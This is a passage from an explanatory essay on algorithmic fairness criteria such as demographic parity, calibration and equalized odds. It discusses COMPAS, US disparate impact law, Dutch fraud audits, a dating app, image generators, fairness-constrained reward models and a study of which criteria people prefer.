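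This defence is more modest than it may first appear. Foulds and Pan reject Moritz Hardt's view that a paper adopting demographic parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed", but they also think parity is inappropriate where a disparity has a known legitimate cause. To the objection that a bank could meet parity by deliberately choosing unqualified people, they reply that developers can decide not to build such a system. That is reasonable advice for well-meaning developers, but it gives a regulator no protection against developers who are not well-meaning.

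### Whether groups have claims

Hinsch offers the clearest version of a common objection to all group criteria:

1. The basic sources of moral claims are persons, not groups.
2. A group therefore cannot have been treated unfairly if none of its members has been.
3. Unequal selection rates can exist even when the procedure treats every person fairly.
4. Unequal rates are therefore not, in themselves, procedurally unfair.

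The conclusion follows, but it covers less than it seems to, because individuals can have complaints about rates. In the flood case, a suburban resident can object, on their own behalf, to having a tenth of a city resident's chance of rescue. Hinsch's argument for representation also starts from what people can claim on behalf of their interests. He objects to treating equal rates as a matter of procedural fairness, but he thinks they are sometimes a matter of distributive justice.

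### Levelling down

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that equal rates have no moral importance of their own:

1. If equal rates mattered in themselves, there would always be at least some reason to bring them about.
2. In some cases, equalising rates makes some people worse off and nobody better off.
3. There is no reason at all to do that.
4. Equal rates therefore do not matter in themselves.

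His example is a system that diagnoses tumours. Malignant tumours kill patients who go untreated, but the treatment has very bad side effects. Among patients with a tumour, 50% of the majority and 20% of the minority have a malignant one. With 1,000 such patients in each group, a perfect system would diagnose 500 malignant tumours in the majority and 200 in the minority. To diagnose malignant tumours at the same rate in both groups, it would have to make at least 300 mistakes. It could miss 300 malignant tumours in the majority, send 300 minority patients for treatment they do not need, or make some mistakes of each kind.

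Some egalitarians, including Larry Temkin, accept that levelling down can make things better in one respect, equality. Thomsen replies that these egalitarians care about how good people's whole lives are, and a diagnosis is not a good of that kind. Egalitarians would also object more to taking from the worse-off than to taking from the better-off. Demographic parity does not distinguish between the two, so following it could even mean harming a group that is already worse off.

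The objection also applies to other parity criteria, so it gives no reason to replace demographic parity with one of them. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 99% of the majority and 95% of the minority, and nobody can improve the second figure. Equal accuracy would then require more wrong diagnoses in the majority. Thomsen concludes that none of the parity conditions explains what is bad about indirect discrimination, and proposes instead that such discrimination is bad when it causes harm.

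Levelling down is also less of a concern when the number of benefits is fixed. Thomsen discusses a university with 100 places, where any change in the ranking that takes a place from one applicant gives it to another. Similarly, the bank with 900 loans could approve more people in group 2 only by approving fewer in group 1. Thomsen judges such cases by how vulnerable people are. A refusal does more harm to someone with no other source of credit, so his view can still support shifting loans towards a vulnerable group. The purpose would be to reduce harm, and the right shift need not make the rates equal.

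### Whether base rates reflect different claims

Critics of equal rates can also argue directly from the difference in base rates:

1. People who would repay have a stronger claim to a loan than people who would default.
2. A larger share of group 1 would repay.
3. A fair bank would therefore approve a larger share of group 1.

Foulds and Pan answer that such arguments assume that a person's risk measures what they deserve and that the groups' risks differ for legitimate reasons. Past injustice can undermine both assumptions. The first is more plausible for loans than for many other benefits, because a default can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. It is much less plausible for rescue from a flood, where a lower chance of success does not weaken a person's claim to be rescued.

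Benjamin Eva applies a similar idea to scores. His criterion, base rate tracking, requires differences between groups in average risk scores to match differences in their base rates:

E[S|G=1] − E[S|G=2] = P(Y=1|G=1) − P(Y=1|G=2).

In the loan example, scores of 0.8 for high incomes and 0.3 for low incomes meet Eva's criterion, because they average 0.60 in group 1 and 0.45 in group 2. Scores with equal averages violate it. Eva relies on the intuition that treating two groups as equally risky is unfair if one is in fact riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that this intuition holds everywhere. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people consider this equal treatment a model of fairness.

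Base rate tracking rules out equal average scores when base rates differ, but it allows equal approval rates. A bank could report accurate scores and then use separate thresholds to approve 45% of each group.

### COMPAS and the case for calibration

Much of the philosophical debate grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It estimates the risk of reoffending from a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.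 Other researchers added that Black and white defendants with the same score had reoffended at about the same rate.

Both descriptions were correct. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and separate work by Chouldechova then showed that such criteria usually conflict when base rates differ. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which comparison between predictions and outcomes matters for fairness, and neither was asking for equal rates of high-risk labels.

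Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, sides with calibration within groups:

P(Y=1|S=s, G=g) = s for every score s and group g.

He considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that only calibration might be necessary for fairness. To rule out the others, he describes a plainly fair algorithm that violates them. He rejects demographic parity quickly, because a perfect predictor can violate it. His main example also applies when base rates are equal. People in two rooms hold coins with different known chances of landing heads. An algorithm scores each coin by its chance of heads and predicts heads if that chance is above one half. The numbers might be as follows.

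| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chances of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated and nobody could make better predictions from the information available, yet demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all fail. The case also shows a gap in the argument from biased records, because two groups can be equal on average, with no errors in the data, and an imperfect but unbiased system may still select them at different rates. Yeom and Tschantz would call this disparity amplification. Hedden would deny that it is unfair, but he allows that a difference in rates may be evidence of unfairness elsewhere.

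Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi wrote a reply to the coin example, which Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. They argue that the algorithm in the example knows each coin's own chance, whereas a bank estimates an applicant's chance from other people's records, so a criterion that is unnecessary for the coins may still matter in lending. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues against the remaining criterion, calibration, on the grounds that people do not usually regard a lack of it in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that algorithms should not face a different standard.

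Hedden also limits his claim to predictions. An unfair decision can be based on a fair prediction, so even if he is right about predictions, his argument does not settle how many loans each group should get.

### What a calibrated score means

People often defend calibration by saying that a calibrated score "means the same thing" in every group. The philosopher Lily Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that calibration cannot guarantee this, because everyone belongs to many groups.

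Suppose 80% of high-income applicants repay in both group 1 and group 2, so a score of 0.8 is calibrated for both. Half of the high-income applicants in each group are under 30, and 70% of these younger applicants repay, compared with 90% of the older ones. A 25-year-old high earner in group 2 has a score of 0.8. Her chance of repaying is 80% if she is judged as a high earner in group 2, but 70% if she is judged as a high earner under 30. Calibration between groups 1 and 2 gives no reason to prefer the first figure. Philosophers call the question of which group to judge her by the reference class problem.

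Adding more groups does not fully remove the difficulty. For any imperfect predictor, the people it gets wrong form a group for which its scores are not calibrated. Developers can still narrow the problem in practice by checking calibration in many overlapping groups.

Hu extends the challenge to every group criterion meant to show fairness to individuals, including equal rates. In the earlier table of approvals by group and sex, a woman in group 1 belonged to two groups with 50% approval rates, but only 30% of women in group 1 were approved.

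One response is to care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or sex. This requires explaining why these groups matter more than others, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat as a moral question in its own right in *Relative notions of fairness*. If the explanation is that these groups have suffered injustice, the case for calibration relies on the same history as the case for equal rates.

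### Procedure and distribution

Hinsch thinks that the conflict between criteria disappears once procedural fairness is separated from distributive justice. For procedures, he accepts a single formal criterion, equal predictive values for both positive and negative predictions, which amounts to sufficiency. His argument has three main steps:

1. A fair procedure exposes people in every group to the same risk of an unjustified disadvantage.
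2. A decision-maker must estimate that risk from all the available evidence, which includes the prediction but not the outcome.
3. Predictive values use exactly this evidence, while false positive rates start from an outcome that the decision-maker does not yet know.

Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger can use the false positive rate to work out his risk of a false alarm, but the security staff cannot know that he is harmless. Hinsch sees no general duty to act on what other people know about themselves when one has reason to be uncertain about it.

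He adds that error rates can differ simply because base rates do. But a gap in predictive values does not prove a double standard either. In the coin case the values are 75% and 60%, even though the base rates are equal and the algorithm applies one threshold to accurate scores. Sufficiency also permits the bank that approves 99% of one group and 1% of the other. Hinsch can object to that bank only on distributive grounds, so his view relies heavily on distributive justice.

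Hinsch sets two requirements. The burden on each person must be proportionate to what the procedure achieves, with special attention to those whom a refusal hurts most, and the overall distribution of benefits and burdens in society must be just. Equal rates can matter for the second requirement. He leaves the acceptable level of individual burden to common sense and a fair political process.

### Where the two sides disagree

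Suppose the groups' recorded repayment rates differ by 15 percentage points, 5 because of errors in the records and 10 because of unjustly low pay. Someone who trusts the records could accept a 15-point gap in approval rates. Someone who knows about the errors, but thinks a bank is responsible only for its own decisions, could accept a 10-point gap. Someone who thinks the bank must also avoid passing on the injustice in pay would want no gap.

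The disagreement over the 5 points is factual, and evidence can sometimes settle it. A lender could make some small loans without looking at credit histories and see who repays. Crime is harder to check, because many offences never enter the records. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. If so, records of reoffending may exaggerate the difference between the groups. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on such records, so the bias would distort ProPublica's error rates as well as the evidence for calibration.

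Better records would not settle the disagreement over the other 10 points. Hellman thinks that anyone who deals with victims of an injustice has a reason not to extend it, even if somebody else caused it. Hinsch holds that fair procedures can still leave unjust inequalities, and that removing those inequalities also takes redistribution and other direct measures. On his view, a bank could treat its applicants fairly while the government remained responsible for correcting their incomes. An underpaid applicant would still have to go without a loan until the government did so.

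## Which criterion suits which decision

Some disputes about fairness criteria are moral, but others arise because people have different decisions in mind. Five questions help to narrow the choice:

- Is selection a benefit or a burden? Sensitivity matters more for benefits, and the false positive rate for burdens.
- Does anyone learn the outcome for people who were not selected? If not, selective labels make sensitivity and false positive rates hard to measure.
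- Are the recorded outcomes trustworthy? If not, every criterion that uses Y is suspect.
- Is the number of places fixed? If not, a decision-maker can equalise rates by simply selecting fewer people from the favoured group.
- Does selection help some people much more than others? If so, equal rates do not mean equal benefits.

The answers differ even among common uses of prediction.

| Decision | Selection is usually | Outcome observed for | Main doubt about the records | Number of places |
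|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A benefit | People hired | Managers' appraisals may be biased | The number of vacancies |
| Lending | A benefit, unless the borrower defaults | Approved applicants | Refused applicants are missing | Depends on the lender's funds |
| Fraud checks | A burden | People investigated | They reflect where the agency looked | Depends on staff |
| Dating recommendations | A benefit | Users who see each other's profiles | Likes may reflect prejudice | A few profiles a day |

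### Hiring and lending in the United States

American law forbids both unequal treatment by group and disparate impact. A practice has an unlawful disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment statute, in 1991.

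Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe three steps in a disparate impact case under Title VII:

1. The worker shows that a practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group. With an automated system, the evidence is usually statistical, such as a gap in selection rates.
2. The employer can reply with the business-necessity defence, by showing that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
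3. The worker can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal, and that the employer could find it without undue hardship.

Lenders have faced a similar test, which Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* summarises for banks.

A gap in selection rates is therefore only the first step in a claim. In the earlier example of 900 loans, a bank that approved everyone with a high income selected 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. The bank could reply that income predicts repayment, and that its rule brings in 720 repayments, more than any other rule based on income alone. To win, the claimant would then need to find further information, such as records of rent payments, that would let the bank narrow the gap without losing many repayments.

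Equal rates are not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency let employees compete for promotion only if they passed a written test. Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate, but the agency then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates did not excuse the test, because Title VII mainly protects individual employees rather than groups. Employers also cannot set a separate pass mark for each race, because Congress banned that practice for employment tests in 1991.

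The third step is difficult for workers, because they would have to match the employer's model without its data or computing power. Cen and colleagues propose a method that needs less of both. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, uses them to estimate the best available trade-offs between prediction error and the gap in selection rates, and extrapolates to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model falls well short of those trade-offs, less discriminatory alternatives probably exist. The claimant still needs a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, so a court would have reason to be cautious.

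Federal agencies have meanwhile largely abandoned disparate impact. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025, directing them to eliminate this form of liability as far as possible, as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* explains. An executive order cannot rewrite a statute, but it can change which cases the government brings and which regulations it keeps:

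- In employment, the EEOC told its investigators on September 15, 2025 to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025).
- In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that ends disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that lenders will face claims only where evidence such as emails shows intentional bias.
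- In housing, the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove all its disparate impact regulations, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* describes.
- In programmes that receive federal money, the Justice Department removed its disparate impact rules in December 2025. The National Law Review lists the Interior and Transportation departments among those that followed.
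- In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidelines would also weaken the test. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026). Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the worker proved otherwise, and any alternative would have to serve the employer equally well. In the department's view, a disparity may serve as evidence of intentional discrimination but not as a separate ground for liability (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026).

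The opinion does not bind the courts. Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* points out that workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and state laws. In housing, a 2015 Supreme Court decision allows such claims regardless of the department's regulations. For lenders, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules, and predicts lawsuits over the federal change. In October 2026, Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reported that the Supreme Court would review the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and that the case could affect employment law.

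The administration mainly argues that liability without intent pushes companies into making decisions by race. This has some force, because an employer may find it cheaper to adjust its selections until the rates match than to prove that a test is job-related. But an employer that can justify its test may keep using it despite the gap, so the law does not demand equal rates. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, sees the central question as whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A rule that requires proof of intent does little for those applicants, because a model's decisions don't come with evidence of motive, such as emails.

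In hiring, demographic parity is best used as a trigger for investigation. If hiring rates differ between groups, the employer should have to show which job requirements explain the gap, and an auditor can then check conditional demographic parity using only those requirements. Criteria based on error rates are less reliable here, because performance appraisals may be biased and nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In lending, equal approval rates are harder to defend as a target, because lenders have better evidence about outcomes and a loan that ends in default can hurt the borrower.

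### Fraud checks on Dutch students

In a fraud check, D=1 means an agency investigates someone and Y=1 means the person has broken the rules. Honest people gain nothing from being investigated.

Dutch auditors often compare the people an agency investigates with the population they come from. If a group makes up 20% of students with a grant, it should make up 20% of the students whom the agency checks. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* calls this measure "demographic population representativity", which is another name for demographic parity. The organisation Algorithm Audit applied it in a 2024 report for the Dutch education agency, on checks of students' eligibility for their grants. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends the same test in its 2025 framework on risk profiling.

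The case for this measure rests on the problem of selective labels. Suppose 5% of the students in each of two groups misuse their grants, and the agency checks a random 20% of one group and 10% of the other. Its records will show twice as many cases per student in the first group. An auditor relying on those records might conclude that the extra checks were justified, but comparing selection rates would show that the agency checked the first group twice as often.

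The argument against equal rates is that they can burden honest people in one group more than in the other. Suppose misuse really is more common in group 2, and the agency checks 100 students from each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a grant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students who misuse it | 50 | 100 |
| Checks that find misuse | 40 | 80 |
| Checks on honest students | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |

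An honest student in group 1 is nearly three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest student in group 2. A higher false positive rate here means extra investigations of people who did nothing wrong, whereas in lending it meant extra loans, which some borrowers might welcome. Equal false positive rates are therefore a better aim for fraud checks, at least in principle.

An audit of selection rates alone would miss this problem, as in the Dutch researchers' mortgage example. The researchers mention a 2025 study that used demographic parity to examine the over-representation of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system. They consider demographic parity irrelevant where only equal error rates matter, as may be the case in court judgments.

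To estimate false positive rates, the agency could check some students at random. With 250 random checks in each group, the estimated difference in misuse would typically be off by about 2.3 percentage points, so the agency could probably detect the true difference of 5 points but not a much smaller one. A drawback is that more than 450 of the 500 students checked would be honest.

In the example, ordinary checks already reveal a gap in predictive value, finding misuse 40% of the time in group 1 and 80% in group 2. This gap does not prove a double standard, but it is a good reason to continue the audit even when selection rates are equal.

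### Breeze and the claim to be seen

Recommendation systems distribute attention. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so showing one person more often usually means showing someone else less. When Breeze surveyed its users, some said they saw too little ethnic diversity. The company suspected its algorithm showed white users more often and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights what it was allowed to do about this.

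de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024), in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, analyse the Institute's decision of September 2023. The algorithm had no access to users' ethnicity or photographs. It used profile texts and past likes to estimate how likely two people were to match, and favoured the likelier pairs. The Institute concluded that this indirectly discriminated against non-white users. Breeze had offered no justification, so it had to prevent the effect. Doing so would not count as positive discrimination, because it would give non-white users a more equal position and not a privileged one.

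The decision is advisory, and its factual basis is thin because the Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions that its mostly white users tended to prefer white partners and that the algorithm therefore showed non-white users less often. The Institute did not examine whether Breeze could have justified the algorithm. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a justification was possible, since helping users find matches is plausibly a legitimate aim. That justification would depend largely on whether another algorithm could help users find matches with less harm to non-white users.

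Demographic parity would require the dating app Breeze to give the average non-white user as much exposure as the average white user. The two researchers see no obvious reason why one ethnic group should have a weaker claim to be seen. The objection is that users have preferences, and ignoring them leads to worse suggestions. The Institute accepted that users may have ethnic preferences but said that a dating app may not amplify them. It did not make clear whether an app may reproduce them.

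That distinction is harder to draw than it looks. Suppose users like 12% of the group 1 profiles they see and 10% of the group 2 profiles.

| How the app shows profiles | Views per person, groups 1 and 2 | Likes per person, groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 100, 100 | 12, 10 |
| In proportion to popularity | 120, 100 | 14.4, 10 |

In the second row, the app reproduces the preference in its choice of profiles, but the gap in likes grows from 20% to 44% because the preference counts once when the app decides whom to show and again when users decide whom to like. If the app showed only the most popular profiles, the less popular group might not be shown at all. This is a good argument for making equal exposure the default, since users can still act on their preferences.

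Some differences in exposure are harmless. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a dating app that stops showing the profiles of a minority's members because they find partners quickly and leave. Conditional demographic parity handles this case by comparing people who are equally active. But popularity would be a bad choice of feature, because conditioning on it would excuse the preference that caused the complaint.

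Breeze also has trouble measuring the gap because European data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity. Breeze could ask users for explicit consent, but those who agreed might not be representative. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias, but dating apps are not on its high-risk list.

One remedy that needs no data on ethnicity is to make all recommendations mutual, as Luiz Pizzato and Cameron Silvestrini suggested in 2011. An app that shows Anna to Ben must then also show Ben to Anna, so even a popular user who sees ten profiles a day appears to only ten people a day. This limits the attention that popular users receive, but it doesn't guarantee any to the least popular, whom the algorithm might match with nobody.

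### What an image generator should draw

For image generators, researchers apply fairness criteria to the people in the images rather than to applicants. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) finds three aims in the literature. "Demographic parity" means an even split, such as half men and half women. "Proportional representation" means matching real-world figures, such as a country's workforce statistics. "Performance parity" means drawing every group equally well.

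The name "demographic parity" is misleading here. In the Dutch audits, it means that a group's share of the people selected equals its share of the population. For the prompt "engineer", that gives an even split between men and women only if the population is all adults. If the population is engineers, it gives the real-world share of men and women in the profession. Choosing between an even split and the real-world share therefore means choosing a population.

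Existing models have often missed both targets. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within ±5% of US workforce figures. In another study they cite, women made up 25% of the engineers in a model's training data but only about 10% of the engineers it drew. This model exaggerated the imbalance in its data, so one can criticise the result without first choosing a target.

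The choice of target matters more once a model stops exaggerating real imbalances between groups. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are. This effect is a reason to match real proportions when a newspaper illustrates today's workforce, and to use an even split in a careers brochure, where a realistic picture might suggest to girls that engineering is not for them. A general-purpose model often lacks the information to distinguish these uses.

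Smith and colleagues complain that researchers rarely defend the targets they choose. They also distinguish "target fairness", which sets an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which adds a limit on how far a model may depart from it. Checking that limit reliably requires enough images. If a model draws women half of the time, a sample of 50 images will fall outside a band of 45–55% women almost half of the time by chance. With 400 images, that happens about 4% of the time.

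Even a model that achieves the right overall shares can misrepresent individual people. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, studied programs that sharpen blurred photographs. One of them, PULSE, had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. When the researchers used PULSE on a data set of 80% dogs and 20% cats, it turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats.

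"Representation demographic parity" requires a program to give members of every group the same chance of appearing as members of their own group. This is closer to equal sensitivity than to equal selection rates. It conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group is a majority and the program sometimes confuses it with others. With 80 dogs, 20 cats and an error rate of 10% for each, the program turns 8 dogs into cats and 2 cats into dogs, leaving 74 dogs and 26 cats. To keep the totals at 80 and 20, it must make the same number of mistakes in each direction, but four mistakes each way would be an error rate of 5% for dogs and 20% for cats.

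An audit's result also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. Jalal and colleagues prove that if a program cannot perfectly distinguish South Asian from East Asian faces, it cannot represent groups equally both when the groups are white and Asian and when they are white, South Asian and East Asian. They prefer a method that randomly picks one of the possible original faces, weighted by how likely each is. This method achieves proportional representation for any grouping, but members of small groups still suffer more errors.

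### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses to a prompt, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model favours some groups, the language model may do so too.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints to the training of the reward model. It adapts three criteria, including demographic parity, which here requires the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred to be the same for every group. This is closer to equal accuracy than to equal selection rates, because a high probability means that the reward model agrees with people's choices. The paper's "counterfactual fairness"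 imposes the same condition among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age, so it is a form of conditional demographic parity.

They trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences with information about the people who gave them, and tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some of these questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table shows the bias in answers to the ambiguous questions. Scores closer to zero are better.

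| Language model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | "Counterfactual fairness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

No criterion was best for every model and test. Demographic parity cut Gemma's bias score by more than half and lowered its accuracy on these questions only from 63.9% to 63.2%. It raised accuracy slightly for Qwen and by more than four points for Phi. Conditional demographic parity reduced bias most in Phi and Qwen. On a separate test of toxic language, equalized odds gave the best results for Gemma and Phi, and demographic parity gave the best results for Qwen.

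The BBQ comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training. The differences between the three constraints suggest that the choice of criterion also matters, at least for Gemma. All three language models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people now use.

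Predicting preferences equally well across groups is a reasonable aim, since a reward model that predicts one group's preferences badly will probably produce a language model that serves that group badly. But a developer could also achieve equality by predicting everyone else's preferences less well.

### Which criteria people prefer

Asking people which criterion they find fair can show whether a decision-maker could defend its choice to the public, though it does not settle which criterion is fair. Earlier studies have had mixed results. For predictions of crime and cancer risk, people's judgements mostly matched demographic parity. In a study of bail, a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates. For screening job applicants, people rated systems with equal opportunity or equalized odds as fairer than systems with demographic parity.

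Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether guidance changes such preferences, in an experiment published in the journal *AI and Ethics*. They recruited 109 science and engineering students at the University of Zurich in March 2024. The participants read about an American employment agency that uses predictions to give unemployed people places in a job coaching programme. The predictions favoured white over Black job seekers on all four measures in the study. (The published rates cannot all be right. Among white job seekers, the 88% selected and the 19% or so wrongly refused would together exceed the whole group.)

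The researchers randomly assigned 54 participants to choose directly among four criteria. The other 55 each answered two questions, and their answers determined the criterion. The first question was who benefits: everyone in the programme, only participants who then find a job, or everyone whom the agency classifies correctly. The second was whether to compare all job seekers or only those who could find a job after coaching.

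| Criterion | Direct choice | Guided choice | Guided choice if answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 (35%) | 6 (11%) | 17% |
| Demographic parity | 14 (26%) | 8 (15%) | 17% |
| Equal opportunity | 17 (31%) | 31 (56%) | 50% |
| Equal share who get coaching and find a job | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) | 17% |

The last criterion is a form of utility-based parity that counts only people who find a job as benefiting. Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance made people more likely to choose this criterion, as the number who did rose from 4 to 10. They report a z-score of 3.28 for this increase, which would be strong evidence, but these counts give only about 1.7, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

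The questionnaire's design offers a simpler explanation for the larger change, towards equal opportunity. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to that criterion, so half of the guided participants would have ended up there by answering at random. The researchers found that the guided choices did not differ significantly from random answers. The experiment therefore shows that a questionnaire's design can affect which criterion people end up with, but it does not show that thinking about benefits leads people to prefer a particular one.

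After choosing a criterion, participants calculated the gap between the groups under it and rated the fairness of the agency's decisions. They rated the decisions as less fair when the gap was larger, and the guided and unguided participants gave similar ratings overall. Each criterion came with its own fixed gap, so the experiment could not fully separate people's reaction to the gap from their view of the criterion. The participants were also young, technically trained and unaffected by the decisions, so unemployed people competing for the places might have answered differently.

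Kandul and colleagues warn that others could use this kind of guidance to manipulate preferences. An agency that wanted support for equal opportunity could use the same two questions and report that most people had chosen equal opportunity.
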